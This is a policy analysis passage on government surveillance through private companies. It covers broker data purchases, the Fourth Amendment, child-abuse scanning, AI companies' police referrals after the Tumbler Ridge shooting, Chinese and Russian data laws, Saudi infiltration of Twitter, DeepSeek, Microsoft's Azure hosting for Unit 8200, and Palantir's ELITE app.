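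The panel recommended that agencies catalogue the data they buy and set stricter rules for sensitive data, but it did not recommend a ban. It thought the data clearly valuable and, according to CBS News, warned that US agencies would be at a "significant disadvantage" to foreign adversaries if they lost access to certain datasets. ODNI published common rules in 2024 and its first report on the agencies' purchases in September 2026. In *Where Is Federal Law Enforcement's Data-Buying Transparency?*, Sherman (2026) wants Congress to require similar disclosure from law enforcement agencies.

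Brokers come close to monitoring the whole population, but the government's documented use of their data is much narrower. Venntel's 250 million devices equal about three quarters of the US population, although some were abroad and some people own several. CBP averaged about 75 searches a day, but one search of a busy place can return thousands of phones, so the number of searches is a poor measure of how many people's movements officers saw.

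### What *Chatrie* may change

Since *Chatrie*, police conduct a search when they obtain Location History from Google, but it is disputed whether they also conduct one when they buy similar data from a broker.

*Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling* (Laperruque and Ringrose, 2026) argues that the decision lays the foundation for requiring a warrant. On its reading, people keep constitutional protection for sensitive data unless they shared it because they wanted the company to see or use it. Someone who opens a flashlight app does not want a broker to record where she goes, and her claim is arguably stronger than Chatrie's, since he had switched on Location History. Whether the government paid for the data should then make no difference. Justice Alito's dissent gives this reading some support. According to the National Constitution Center, he took the majority to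 protect "any sensitive personal information" that third parties collect and own.

Just Security's *Fencing with Fourth Amendment* reads the decision more narrowly. The police had compelled Google to produce the data, and the opinion "tells us nothing" about whether the government may buy data like any other customer. An older case, *Maryland v. Macon* (1985), helps the government here. The Supreme Court held that an undercover officer who bought a magazine in a shop had not searched anything.

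The narrow reading is right about what the Court decided. The magazine comparison is less convincing because the shop sold its own goods, while a broker sells records of other people's movements. If users reasonably see those records as their own, it is hard to explain why they should lose protection when a third company profits from the records.

Courts may take years to settle the question. Babel Street's published terms bar customers from citing Locate X data in court or using it to obtain a warrant. An agent can follow a lead from Locate X and then gather other evidence, and the defendant may never learn how the case began. Resch found no court that had ruled directly on such purchases.

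Congress could act faster but has not. In April 2024 the House voted 219–199 for the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would stop agencies from buying data they would otherwise need a court order to demand. The Senate never voted on it. In 2026, a bipartisan group tried to add a warrant requirement for purchases to the renewal of Section 702, but Section 702 then lapsed without any reform.

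### Chats on the data market

If the SCA covers chatbots, it prohibits OpenAI or Anthropic from selling users' conversations to anyone without consent. It does not stop them from selling names and IP addresses to private buyers, so users depend on the companies' privacy policies and state law for that protection.

Chats can also reach brokers without the developer's involvement. In December 2025, the security company Koi reported that a group of browser extensions with about eight million users had been copying people's conversations with ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and other chatbots. The extensions' publisher shared browsing data with an affiliated data broker. There is no public evidence that an agency has bought such chats, but the agencies' argument about willing sellers would also apply to those purchases. An agency with its own language model could search purchased chats by subject. According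 to MLex's *ACLU, others support Anthropic's US challenge to security risk label* (2026), the ACLU and other groups cited agencies' bulk purchases of Americans' data when they defended Anthropic's right to warn about mass surveillance with AI.

### Child abuse reports and the scanning behind them

US law requires communications and computing providers to report apparent child sexual abuse material when they learn of it. The reports go to the CyberTipline of the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, a nonprofit that forwards them to police. A large provider that knowingly fails to report can be fined up to $850,000 the first time and $1 million after that. The law does not require providers to look for the material, but many choose to.

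Most scanning works by hash matching. Software turns each uploaded image into a short digital fingerprint, called a hash, and compares it with the fingerprints of images that people have already identified as abuse. This cannot find new images, so companies also use classifiers, which are machine learning models that estimate whether an unfamiliar image shows abuse. Anthropic (2026) separates the two in its figures for January to June 2026:

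| How Anthropic classed the report | Reports |
|---|---|
| Match with a known image | 12,614 |
| New material found by a classifier | 2,018 |
| Grooming, enticement, trafficking or imminent risk to a child | 193 |
| Total submitted | 15,079 |

The categories add up to 254 fewer than the total, and Anthropic does not explain the difference. OpenAI submitted 126,597 reports in the same six months, about 159 for every government request it received. Companies therefore volunteer far more reports to the authorities than they receive demands from them, and they scan many innocent people's files to find the material.

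A match with a known image is strong evidence, but a classifier can misread an innocent picture. In 2022, the New York Times described a father who had photographed his toddler's swollen genitals for a doctor. Google's software flagged the images, and the company closed his account and reported him. The police cleared him, but Google refused to restore the account.

### When a private search needs no warrant

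The Fourth Amendment restrains the government, so a company that scans its own servers does not violate it. In *United States v. Jacobsen* (1984), the Supreme Court explained what police may do with the results of a private search. Workers at a delivery company opened a damaged parcel, found bags of white powder and called federal agents. The Court held that the agents could look at the powder without a warrant because the workers had already exposed it.

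This private search rule has two limits. First, it does not apply if the company is acting as the government's agent. The law lets companies decide whether to scan, which matters partly because a court could treat each scan as a government search if Congress ordered companies to scan every upload. Second, the police may not go further than the company did. In 2016, Neil Gorsuch, then an appeals judge, applied that limit to an email in which AOL's software had matched one of four attachments. The clearinghouse had opened all four, and the court held that it was acting for the government and had exceeded AOL's search.

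Appeals courts disagree about whether police need a warrant to open an image that matched a hash but that no employee had looked at. The Fifth and Sixth Circuits don't require one, reasoning that the match had already made the file's contents almost certain. The Ninth Circuit held in 2021 that an officer who opened four such files needed a warrant because he learned something new by doing so. A classifier's finding is less certain than a hash match, so the case for requiring a warrant is stronger when a classifier flagged the image and no employee has checked it. Officers could normally use the company's report to apply for a warrant.

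When an AI company refers a violent chat to the police, an employee has often read it first. Officers can probably read the same messages without a warrant, but they probably need one to get the rest of the user's history.

### How a company decides to call the police

The SCA's emergency exception also applies when no officer has asked for data, so a company can send a threatening chat to the police on its own initiative.

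OpenAI uses software to flag accounts that may break its rules on violence. Employees then decide whether to ban the user and whether to refer the case to police. In August 2025, the company said it might contact police about an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others, but that it was not referring cases of self-harm, out of respect for users' privacy.

Anthropic requires valid legal process before disclosing user data unless it believes there is an emergency that "may result in imminent physical harm or death" and that prompt disclosure may avert it. The policy covers government requests and does not specify when Anthropic would contact the police without being asked, who would decide, or how certain they would have to be.

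### Tumbler Ridge

On February 10, 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people and herself in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier. The company gave its fullest explanation in a February 26 letter from its vice president of global policy to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon (O'Leary, 2026).

OpenAI's software detected the account in June 2025 and sent it to human reviewers. They banned it for breaking the usage policy and considered whether to alert police, but found no "credible and imminent planning" of violence. O'Leary's letter does not describe the messages, so outsiders cannot tell from it whether the reviewers judged them reasonably under the rules at the time.

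The ban also failed to keep Van Rootselaar off ChatGPT. OpenAI had a system for catching banned users who opened new accounts, but the company discovered her second account only after her name became public. It then gave that account to the police.

O'Leary writes that OpenAI has since made its criteria more flexible. The company can now treat a user as an imminent risk even if the conversation does not reveal the target, method and timing of an attack. Mental health and behavioural experts now help with difficult cases. Under the new rules, OpenAI would have referred the account. It also promised to set up a direct contact with Canadian police, improve its detection of returning users and periodically review the thresholds at which its software flags violence.

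It is unclear when the criteria changed. O'Leary dates the work with experts to "several months ago", and Global News reported that OpenAI did not answer repeated questions about the exact timing. If the new criteria were in place before the shooting, OpenAI might have alerted the police in time if it had reviewed the accounts it had already banned a second time.

Solomon asked for such a review in March. *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026) reports that he wanted OpenAI to reassess every message it had flagged in the past year and decide whether to refer it to the national police. The Logic reported that ministers had already threatened to impose changes through planned privacy and online harms bills. CIPPIC, a Canadian technology law clinic, describes talks about letting Canadian experts assess flagged chats. These first responses changed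 OpenAI's commitments but did not yet create a legal duty to report.

### Earlier warnings and routine monitoring

The case for earlier reporting is strong when a company has already identified an account and an employee has read the messages. A call to the police then takes away some more of the user's privacy, but it could let officers check whether the person has weapons or needs help. Nobody can know whether a call in June 2025 would have prevented the shooting, but it would at least have let people with access to other records assess the danger.

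Very few of the people who discuss violence with a chatbot are planning any. Suppose that one in ten million of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users in late 2025 was preparing an attack, and that a filter caught 90% of them while wrongly flagging one in 100,000 of everyone else. It would flag 72 attackers and about 8,000 other people, including novelists and people frightened by their own thoughts. Employees would have to read all of those chats, and a lower threshold would mean reading more. OpenAI's reviewers evidently refer only a small number, since the company made about 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026.

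A mistaken referral to the police can send armed officers to the home of someone in a mental health crisis, and people who fear such a visit may stop telling a chatbot things they have told nobody else. Companies also have an incentive to report too many people, because the public will hear about an attacker they failed to report but rarely about a harmless person they reported.

In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, the law professor Geist (2026) prefers making companies explain their practices to having them report more users. That seems the better first step, provided that companies also disclose results. If they published their thresholds for reporting users, the number of chats their employees read and the share of referrals that police found credible, governments could see whether a lower threshold would find more attackers or mostly send police to the homes of more innocent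 people.

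## How authoritarian states have used companies to monitor people

OpenAI could decide whether to tell Canadian police about a user it had banned, but Chinese law requires companies that discover prohibited content on their services to stop it from spreading, keep a record and report it to the authorities. Judges in China and Russia are also much less likely to block a demand for user data, because neither country has independent courts.

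### What Chinese law requires

Most of the Chinese duties come from the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the National Intelligence Law. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has translated the first as amended in October 2025 (*Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China*, 2026). The Cyber Policy Portal has a translation of the second, and Tanner's *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law* (2017) analyzes the third.

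| Law | Article | What a company must do |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity Law | 23 | Keep network logs for at least six months |
| Cybersecurity Law | 26 | Learn users' real identities before providing internet access, phone lines, messaging or a place to publish |
| Cybersecurity Law | 30 | Give police and state security agencies "technical support and assistance" |
| Cybersecurity Law | 39 | Store personal information in mainland China (operators of critical infrastructure only) |
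| Cybersecurity Law | 49 | Stop, record and report content that the law bans |
| Data Security Law | 35 | Cooperate when police or state security agencies need data for national security or a criminal investigation |
| National Intelligence Law | 7 | Support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work |

Because of the rules on logs and real names, companies already hold much of the information officials want before any official requests it. When US immigration officials wanted to identify an anonymous critic, they had to subpoena a company that might know only an email address. A Chinese messaging company has to know the user's name from the start. It risks a fine of up to 500,000 yuan, or about $74,000, if it serves people who have not identified themselves. The fine is trivial for a large company, but the authorities can also close its app or revoke its operating licence.

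Article 35 of the Data Security Law requires officials to complete "strict approval formalities" before they obtain data, but not to go to a judge.

### The dispute over the intelligence law

Tanner, an American specialist in Chinese security policy, argues that China's 2017 intelligence law changed what the state expects of companies. An earlier counterespionage law mainly required people to prevent spying against China, while this one requires them to help Chinese agencies gather intelligence. Article 14 lets the agencies demand that help. The law punishes people who "obstruct" intelligence work but does not explain how obstruction differs from declining to assist. It also provides no way to suspend an improper demand while a company contests it. The Government of Canada's *China’s intelligence law and the country’s future intelligence competitions* notes that Article 16 also allows officials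 to enter restricted premises and read or collect files.

Others read the law more narrowly. Gu Bin, a law scholar in Beijing, wrote in an opinion piece that Article 7 is "often misunderstood" and that Western fears are overblown. He thinks the law permits only defensive intelligence work. The Diplomat's *The Real Danger of China's National Intelligence Law* (2019) disputes Gu's piece. Jeremy Daum, an American scholar who translates Chinese laws, argued in 2024 that Article 7 carries no penalty and may never have been meant to make companies collect or share information. He noted that Article 11 concentrates on foreign-linked conduct that endangers China. But he also thought a company would find it hard to resist a direct request from the security services, whatever Article 7 means.

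The two sides differ most over data held abroad. After Australia excluded Huawei from its 5G networks in 2018, the company said Chinese law does not let the government compel telecommunications firms to install backdoors, according to The Strategist's *Huawei and the ambiguity of China's intelligence and counter-espionage laws*. Huawei also commissioned an opinion from a Chinese law firm, which concluded that the intelligence law does not reach Huawei's foreign subsidiaries. But a Swedish law firm, working from an English translation, concluded in 2019 that the law could cover foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. The Financial Times reported that a Chinese vice-minister acknowledged the duty to assist intelligence work but said China asks its companies to obey local laws abroad.

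Gu and Daum may well be right about the text of Article 7, but their reading makes little difference for data stored inside China, because the Cybersecurity Law and the Data Security Law already require companies to cooperate. The US National Counterintelligence and Security Center (NCSC, 2023) says that Chinese laws may also compel Chinese employees of American companies to help with intelligence work. A foreign company therefore takes on much of the risk by deciding to keep data and staff in the country.

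### Yahoo and Shi Tao

In 1999, Yahoo became the first major American internet company to enter the Chinese market. On April 20, 2004, Shi Tao, a journalist in Changsha, attended a meeting about a classified document with instructions for the media on how to help prevent unrest around the anniversary of the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown. That night he emailed his notes from a Yahoo China account to the editor of a pro-democracy website in New York (MacKinnon, 2007, *Shi Tao, Yahoo!, and the lessons for corporate social responsibility*).

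Two days later, the Beijing State Security Bureau asked Yahoo China for the account's registration details, login times, IP addresses and relevant emails. Yahoo's Beijing staff complied the same day. The company's records linked the message to the office of Shi's newspaper. Officers detained him that November. After a two-hour trial, a court sentenced him to ten years in prison for leaking state secrets.

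The court also cited Shi's notebooks and a cheque from the editor, but Yahoo's records were important because investigators who had only an anonymous message could use them to find its source. MacKinnon describes three other cases in which Yahoo gave Chinese authorities information about political writers or activists, all of whom went to prison.

Yahoo's general counsel told the US Congress in 2006 that the company had known nothing about the nature of the investigation. But the bureau had written in its demand, which became public in 2007, that the case concerned state secrets. Yahoo blamed a lawyer in Hong Kong for not sending headquarters a full translation. In November 2007, its chief executive, Jerry Yang, apologized to Shi's mother at a congressional hearing, and the company settled a lawsuit by promising support for the families of two prisoners. China released Shi in August 2013,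 15 months early, according to the Committee to Protect Journalists' *Release of Chinese journalist Shi Tao was long overdue* (2013).

Yahoo told Amnesty International that a company cannot choose whether to comply with government demands for user data, only "whether or not to remain in a country". Hong Kong's privacy commissioner agreed that Yahoo's Beijing staff could have faced arrest if they had refused. Nobody threatened to jail Yahoo's employees when the company fought American intelligence directives three years later.

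That defence does not explain why Yahoo stored the emails in China. The advocacy group Human Rights Watch argued that companies should start by storing user data outside China, since a company with servers there probably cannot avoid taking part in repression. Google and Microsoft did business in China at the time without hosting email there. Chinese authorities could still have pressured the companies' local staff, but the staff would have had less data to hand over.

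### Apple's Chinese iCloud accounts

In February 2018, to comply with China's Cybersecurity Law, Apple moved the iCloud accounts of users in mainland China to a service operated by Guizhou-Cloud Big Data, a company owned by the Guizhou provincial government. Apple also began storing the encryption keys for those accounts in China. Until then it had kept the keys in the United States, so Chinese police who wanted the contents of an account had to go through the American legal system.

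Apple says it controls the keys and has built no backdoors. In 2021 the New York Times reported that Chinese authorities now took their demands to the Guizhou company, avoiding US legal limits on what Apple could give them. The newspaper found no evidence that officials had broken into the accounts, but security experts told it that Apple could hardly stop them if they tried.

Apple's figures suggest that it now discloses user content in response to Chinese legal requests much more often. The Times reported that Apple had disclosed no iCloud content to Chinese authorities in the three years before the move, and had done so in nine cases in the three years after it. In the second half of 2025 alone, Apple disclosed content in response to 293 account requests from mainland China. These requests are targeted and do not show that the state monitors iCloud users as a whole.

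### WeChat's scanning of foreign users

Tencent's WeChat comes much closer to monitoring everybody. It had 1.15 billion monthly users in late 2019, most of them in China, and it blocks politically sensitive messages to and from accounts first registered with a mainland Chinese phone number. Accounts first registered with other numbers appeared to be exempt. *We Chat, They Watch* (2020), by the Citizen Lab research group at the University of Toronto, tested whether WeChat nevertheless examined what the users of those accounts sent each other.

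Surveillance that blocks nothing is hard to detect, so the researchers used the censorship of Chinese accounts to reveal it. WeChat kept a list of hashes of files it had judged sensitive. When somebody sent a new sensitive document to a Chinese account, WeChat let it through, analyzed it afterwards, added its hash to the list and blocked every later copy.

The researchers set up one group chat with three accounts registered in Canada, and another that included a Chinese account. They sent new versions of sensitive files in the Canadian chat, then sent the same files in the mixed chat. The documents named the banned spiritual movement Falun Gong, and the images were copies of a cartoon about the late dissident Liu Xiaobo. If WeChat ignored conversations among foreigners, it should have treated the files as new when they appeared in the mixed chat.

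| File sent in the mixed chat | Blocked after the Canadian accounts had exchanged it | Blocked without that earlier step |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive document | 3 of 3 | 0 of more than 100 |
| Sensitive image | 60 of 60 | 49 of 60 |
| Harmless image with the same hash as a sensitive one | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

The result for sensitive images is less clear than the others because WeChat could already recognize many new images immediately, but Citizen Lab calculated that a gap this large would arise by chance less than once in 1,000 trials. Citizen Lab also used a known flaw in WeChat's hashing method to give harmless pictures the same hashes as sensitive ones. It sent the sensitive pictures only in the Canadian chat and the harmless ones only in the mixed chat. WeChat blocked all 20 harmless pictures, and the only plausible reason is that it had analyzed the sensitive ones when foreigners sent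 them.

A Canadian who shared a political cartoon with another Canadian could therefore help WeChat censor it in China. In ten further tests, including five with a Belgian account, the researchers recalled a document immediately after sending it, but WeChat still blocked it an hour later.

Tencent responded that content shared among international users is private, which does not explain these results. The experiments show that the company scanned foreign users' files to serve a censorship system that Chinese law requires. They covered only documents and images, and they do not show whether WeChat linked the files to their senders or told the Chinese government about them. It is unknown whether officials used the same scans to find individuals.

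### The policing platform in Xinjiang

Police in the Xinjiang region relied mainly on a system built for them, the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, rather than on consumer services that people chose to use, such as Yahoo Mail, iCloud and WeChat. A subsidiary of China Electronics Technology Group Corporation, a state-owned military company, built the platform.

Police and officials used a phone app to send data to the platform and receive instructions from it. For Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression*, the Berlin security firm Cure53 reverse-engineered a November 2017 version of the app. The investigators had no password and could not see the central system, but the app's screens and source code showed what data it collected and what instructions it gave officers.

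Officials entered details such as a person's height, blood type, car colour and religious activities into the platform. It also received data from cameras, checkpoints, electricity meters and petrol stations, where drivers had to swipe their identity cards. Some checkpoints secretly recorded the identifying numbers of people's phones. Human Rights Watch concluded that the system collected data on everyone in Xinjiang.

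The platform sent officers to investigate people whose behaviour it treated as unusual. If the person buying petrol was not the car's registered owner, for example, an officer had to find out why. Officers could also be sent to visit someone who used a lot of electricity, whose phone dropped off the network, or whose relative had a new phone number. When someone on a list passed a checkpoint, the app could instruct officers to collect information, hold the person for interrogation or arrest them immediately.

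Much of this monitoring seems to have used simple if-then rules rather than advanced AI, and it took a lot of labour. One official lamented that colleagues' eyes were red with tiredness. Language models could do some of that work, and Chinese officials have since tried using ChatGPT to plan surveillance.

Simply having an app such as WhatsApp on a phone could draw suspicion, even though encryption could hide what the user wrote. Officers had to record whether people used any of 51 internet tools that the authorities considered suspicious, including WhatsApp, Telegram and many virtual private networks. One woman told Human Rights Watch that police found WhatsApp on her husband's phone and soon afterwards took him to a political education camp.

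Private companies had smaller roles. The app used maps from Baidu, and Xinjiang police bought some of their DNA sequencers from the American company Thermo Fisher. The app's code contained a facial recognition login from the Chinese company Face++, but Human Rights Watch found that the login did not work, and Face++ denied any relationship with the platform. None of the data sources identified in the app was a feed of private messages from a chat company.

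The Chinese government says it needed these measures against terrorism, and attacks such as the 2014 bombing of a market in Urumqi did occur. In 2019 it claimed to have arrested nearly 13,000 terrorists in Xinjiang in five years. Human Rights Watch replies that most of the behaviour the app flagged had no clear connection to violence, and that many of the practices appear to break Chinese law. Police generally need a warrant to search a phone, but former residents described officers taking phones without one, and a legal rule protects people very little if nobody can enforce it against the police.

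### Russia's direct line to the network

In Russia, the state can intercept messages without asking the company for them. Telephone and internet providers must install, at their own expense, equipment known as SORM (from the Russian for "system for operative investigative activities"), which connects the Federal Security Service (FSB) directly to their networks. Officers can select a target and intercept the traffic from their own control room. Like the room in AT&T's San Francisco building, SORM can be used to intercept the communications of people who are not under suspicion, but the FSB operates it as a permanent part of every major network.

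Russian law requires a court order for interception, but officers do not have to show the order to the provider, and technical rules forbid the equipment from keeping a log of interceptions. The provider therefore cannot reject an excessive demand, and an inspector cannot later compare the interceptions with the orders.

Roman Zakharov, the editor of an aviation magazine, challenged this system at the European Court of Human Rights. He could not prove that anyone had listened to his calls. In *Zakharov v. Russia* (2015), the court let him sue anyway, because the secret system could affect any mobile phone user and Russian law offered no effective way to complain. It held unanimously that Russia had violated his right to private life. The judges considered direct access especially open to abuse and found that Russian courts did not usually check whether there were real grounds for suspicion.

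Russia expanded its demands on companies in July 2016 with a set of laws named after the legislator Irina Yarovaya. The laws required telephone companies to keep records of communications for three years and internet services to keep them for one. From 2018, companies also had to store the content of messages and calls for up to six months. Services that encrypted messages had to give the FSB the means to decrypt them.

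In July 2017 the FSB ordered the messaging service Telegram to help decrypt the messages of six users suspected of terrorism-related activity. Telegram answered that it could not do so for its end-to-end encrypted chats without weakening encryption for everyone. One Russian court fined Telegram, and in April 2018 another ordered the authorities to block it. They blocked millions of internet addresses, many belonging to Amazon and Google customers, but most Russians could still use Telegram. The government lifted the ban in 2020. Telegram could survive its refusal partly because its founder, Pavel Durov, had already left Russia. He had run the Russian social network VKontakte and said he lost control of it after refusing to give the FSB data on Ukrainian protest organizers.

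A Telegram user, Anton Podchasov, challenged the decryption order at the European Court of Human Rights. In *Podchasov v. Russia* (2024), the court ruled that storing everyone's messages, giving the security services direct access to them and requiring companies to decrypt end-to-end encrypted chats all violated the right to private life. The ruling had little practical force in Russia, which had left the European human rights system in September 2022. It still matters to the 46 countries that remain, including Britain, where Apple is contesting an encryption notice.

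Nobody outside the Russian government knows how many people the FSB monitors through SORM. The storage laws cover nearly everyone who uses a Russian network, but they do not show whose messages officers read.

### Saudi agents inside Twitter

Saudi Arabia had no such connection to Twitter, which kept its data in the United States, so it recruited Twitter employees. US prosecutors say an aide to Mohammed bin Salman, now the crown prince, cultivated two of them. One, Ahmad Abouammo, who managed media partnerships in the Middle East, received a luxury watch and at least $300,000. He looked up the email address and phone number linked to the account of a prominent anonymous critic of the royal family.

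Ali Alzabarah, a Twitter engineer, went much further. According to prosecutors, he accessed data on more than 6,000 accounts between May and November 2015, although his job gave him no reason to. Saudi police had already asked Twitter for data on at least 33 of those accounts through its emergency process. By using an employee, the Saudi government could get data without going through the company's lawyers.

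Twitter confronted Alzabarah in December 2015, and he flew to Saudi Arabia the next day. He has never stood trial. A jury in San Francisco convicted Abouammo in 2022 of acting as an unregistered foreign agent and other crimes. A Saudi court sentenced Abdulrahman al-Sadhan, an aid worker, to 20 years in prison over an anonymous satirical account. His family believes that the infiltration exposed him, but no public evidence proves it.

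The 6,000 accounts were only about one in 50,000 of Twitter's users at the time, but that is enough for a government that wants to unmask particular critics. An AI developer faces a similar danger if its engineers can look up conversations without recording a reason, and neither a warrant requirement nor a transparency report would reveal the problem.

### DeepSeek and Chinese law

DeepSeek, an AI developer in Hangzhou, became known worldwide when its chatbot topped app store charts in January 2025. It told users in its privacy policy that year that it collected their prompts, uploaded files, IP addresses and typing patterns, and stored this data in China. It also reserved the right to share data with the authorities to comply with the law or government requests.

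The dispute over the intelligence law therefore matters least for DeepSeek's users, whose data is held in China. Chinese police and state security agencies can demand such data under the Cybersecurity Law and the Data Security Law, even if the user lives in Germany. Chinese users have even less anonymity, because they normally sign up with a phone number that their carrier has already tied to a real identity. Rules that took effect in August 2023 also require companies that offer chatbots to the Chinese public to act against and report users who do something illegal, and to keep records of it.

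In January 2025, Italy's privacy regulator ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data, after the company replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. In April, South Korea's regulator found that DeepSeek had sent users' data to companies in China and the United States without consent, and had also sent the text of prompts to Volcano Engine, a cloud company owned by TikTok's owner, ByteDance. DeepSeek said it had sent the prompts to improve its service and had stopped. In June, Berlin's data protection commissioner called the transfers to China unlawful and reported the app to Apple and Google.

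The three regulators' findings concerned storage and transfers, and none reported that the Chinese government had read anyone's chats. An American official went further, telling Reuters in June 2025 that DeepSeek was supporting China's military and intelligence operations and sharing user data with Beijing, but did not publish evidence. The security company Feroot found code on DeepSeek's login page that could send data to China Mobile, a state-owned carrier, but did not see it send any in tests. China's foreign ministry says the government never asks companies to collect or store data illegally, but a demand under the Data Security Law would be legal.

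The public record therefore shows that Chinese agencies can lawfully demand these chats, but it contains no documented case of their doing so. That absence is weak reassurance. Shi Tao's case became known because a court named Yahoo and activists obtained the verdict. Ross does not list DeepSeek among the developers that report government demands. A user abroad whose chats went to an intelligence agency would probably never face a trial where the evidence could emerge.

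Section 702 also lets the US government secretly demand data about foreign users of ChatGPT, but American companies can at least challenge those demands in court, while DeepSeek's users have no comparable protection.

DeepSeek users can avoid exposing their data to the Chinese government more easily than WeChat users can, because anyone can download DeepSeek's models and run them without sending prompts to the company in Hangzhou. If an American cloud company runs the model, American law governs who can demand the prompts.

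## Cloud services and language models as tools for monitoring

When a state rents computing from a cloud company to store and analyze data it has collected itself, the people it monitors may never have used the company's products. No law forces a cloud company to take such a contract, but if it promises not to look at its customers' files, it may not know what it is hosting.

### Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's servers

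The most detailed public case involves Microsoft's cloud platform, Azure, and Unit 8200, the Israeli army's rough equivalent of the NSA. +972 Magazine published *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, a joint investigation with the Guardian and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call, in August 2025. The reporters interviewed 11 sources from Microsoft and Israeli intelligence, and the Guardian obtained internal Microsoft documents.

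Unit 8200 could once store the calls of only tens of thousands of Palestinians it considered suspects. In late 2021 its commander, Yossi Sariel, met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, at the company's headquarters. Engineers from both sides then built a separate area within Azure for the unit, which began storing the calls of millions of people in Gaza and the West Bank. Several sources described the goal as "a million calls an hour".

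That would be 24 million calls a day, or more than four for each of the roughly 5.5 million Palestinians who live there. This was the unit's goal, and no outsider has established whether the unit reached it. The leaked documents suggest that Microsoft's Dutch servers held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data by July 2025, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio. Some of that data belonged to other army units. *Microsoft blocks Israel’s use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*, a Guardian article in the Irish Examiner, puts the calls at up to 8,000 terabytes. At the same rate, that is up to about 140 million hours, or 25 hours for each Palestinian resident.

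If these figures are roughly right, this was population-level monitoring, and it went further than the NSA's telephone records programme because it captured what people said. Three intelligence sources told +972 Magazine that officers had used the archive to plan lethal airstrikes in Gaza. Another said that when the army wanted to arrest someone in the West Bank and lacked a good enough reason, it looked for one in the recordings.

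Several sources said the project had saved Israeli lives. Sariel had wanted wider surveillance since 2015, when attackers previously unknown to the security services carried out a wave of stabbings. Those attacks are a serious argument for looking beyond existing suspects, but no independent body has published a review of the archive's successes like the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's review of American call records.

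### What Microsoft knew and what it withdrew

In May 2025, Microsoft (2025) said it had found no evidence that anyone had used Azure or its AI to harm people in Gaza. After the August investigation, a spokesperson said the company had never been aware of surveillance of civilians or the collection of their calls on its services. The spokesperson also said that the company's work with Unit 8200 concerned cybersecurity and that Nadella had attended only ten minutes of the 2021 meeting.

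According to leaked documents reported by the Guardian, Unit 8200 told Microsoft it wanted to move up to 70% of its data to Azure, including secret and top secret material, and Microsoft expected the partnership to earn hundreds of millions of dollars over five years. An intelligence source said that managers at Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary knew the files were audio and that the unit had run out of space. Microsoft therefore had good reason to know that it was hosting a spy agency's intelligence. There is much less evidence that its American leadership knew the files were the calls of a whole population.

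The Israeli army more broadly denied that Microsoft was working or had worked with it on storing or processing data. Microsoft's president, Smith, contradicted this on September 25, seven weeks after the investigation appeared. He told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had found evidence supporting elements of the Guardian's reporting, including the Israeli defence ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft disabled specific storage and AI subscriptions because its terms of service prohibit mass surveillance of civilians.

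The reviewers worked from Microsoft's own financial statements, documents and messages, and never opened the ministry's files. Smith acknowledged that the Guardian's sources had information Microsoft could not access because of its promises to customers. Those promises, which also protect records such as a hospital's, kept the company from checking what the army had stored.

By then, Unit 8200 had probably moved the recorded calls. Sources told the Guardian that the unit transferred them out of the Netherlands within days of the August article and planned to put them on Amazon's cloud. Neither Amazon nor the army responded to the newspaper's questions. Microsoft's decision left the unit with one fewer supplier, but there is no sign that it lost the recordings.

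The move also led the campaign group Ekō to file a complaint in December 2025 asking Ireland's data protection regulator to investigate Microsoft, whose European headquarters are in Ireland. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Helped Israel Hide Illegal Tracking, Activists Say* (2025) reports that the complaint cites employees who accused the company of helping to remove evidence. Microsoft replied that customers own their data and that the customer had chosen to transfer it, according to AFP's *Microsoft faces complaint in EU over Israeli surveillance data* (2025). Israel's Justice Ministry had already warned in 2022 that lawsuits abroad could force cloud companies to hand over data or restrict their services to Israel.

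Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* closed the matter for the company without changing the September findings. Microsoft still sells the ministry software, cloud services and AI, including translation. It has promised stricter reviews before it signs national security contracts. It is also reconsidering how staff in some countries handle security clearances, which could matter because a clearance can prevent a local employee from telling headquarters what a project is for. The Decoder notes that the summary does not mention staff departures at Microsoft Israel.

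### Palantir and immigration enforcement

Palantir, an American company that sells software for combining and analyzing a customer's data, has worked for ICE since the Obama administration. Fortune (2026) reports that the two agreed on a $30 million contract in 2025 for a platform called ImmigrationOS. The best-documented tool is a related app, Enhanced Leads Identification & Targeting for Enforcement (ELITE). 404 Media's *'ELITE'* revealed in January 2026 that the app maps people ICE might deport, shows a dossier on each and gives a "confidence score" for the person's current address.

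*ICE Gave New Hires Access to Restricted Info on Palantir App* (Loftus, 2026) cites five ICE officials who said that ELITE comes standard on every deportation officer's phone. Some of those officers had not yet passed their background checks. Loftus also reports that the government never published a legally required privacy assessment of the app.

Language models seem to play only a modest part in ELITE. According to *Enhanced Lead Identification and Targeting*, an entry in DHS's public list of its AI systems, commercial models extract addresses from criminal records and warrants, and officers check the results. DHS decided that ELITE is not a "high-impact" use of AI because it outputs only addresses, and therefore exempted it from stricter risk controls. DHS's *AI-Enhanced ICE Tip Processing* describes a separate system that summarises tips from the public.

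In a letter to EFF, Palantir (2026) wrote that ICE uses the ELITE tool to find the likely addresses of specific people, such as those with final removal orders or serious criminal charges, and not to find places where many potential detainees live. According to the letter, other departments supply limited data under sharing agreements, and the software logs every action. Palantir also denied building a "master database" across the government and said that each customer's system is separate.

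EFF responded with sworn testimony from Oregon that agents used ELITE to decide where to conduct sweeps, and that ELITE drew on health department information such as Medicaid data. A leaked user guide also includes instructions for turning off filters and displaying every target in a "Special Operations" dataset. This is better evidence about the use of ELITE for sweeps than a supplier's description of its product's purpose. It does not contradict Palantir's denial of a master database, though EFF argues that an agent who can search several databases from one screen may hardly notice the difference.

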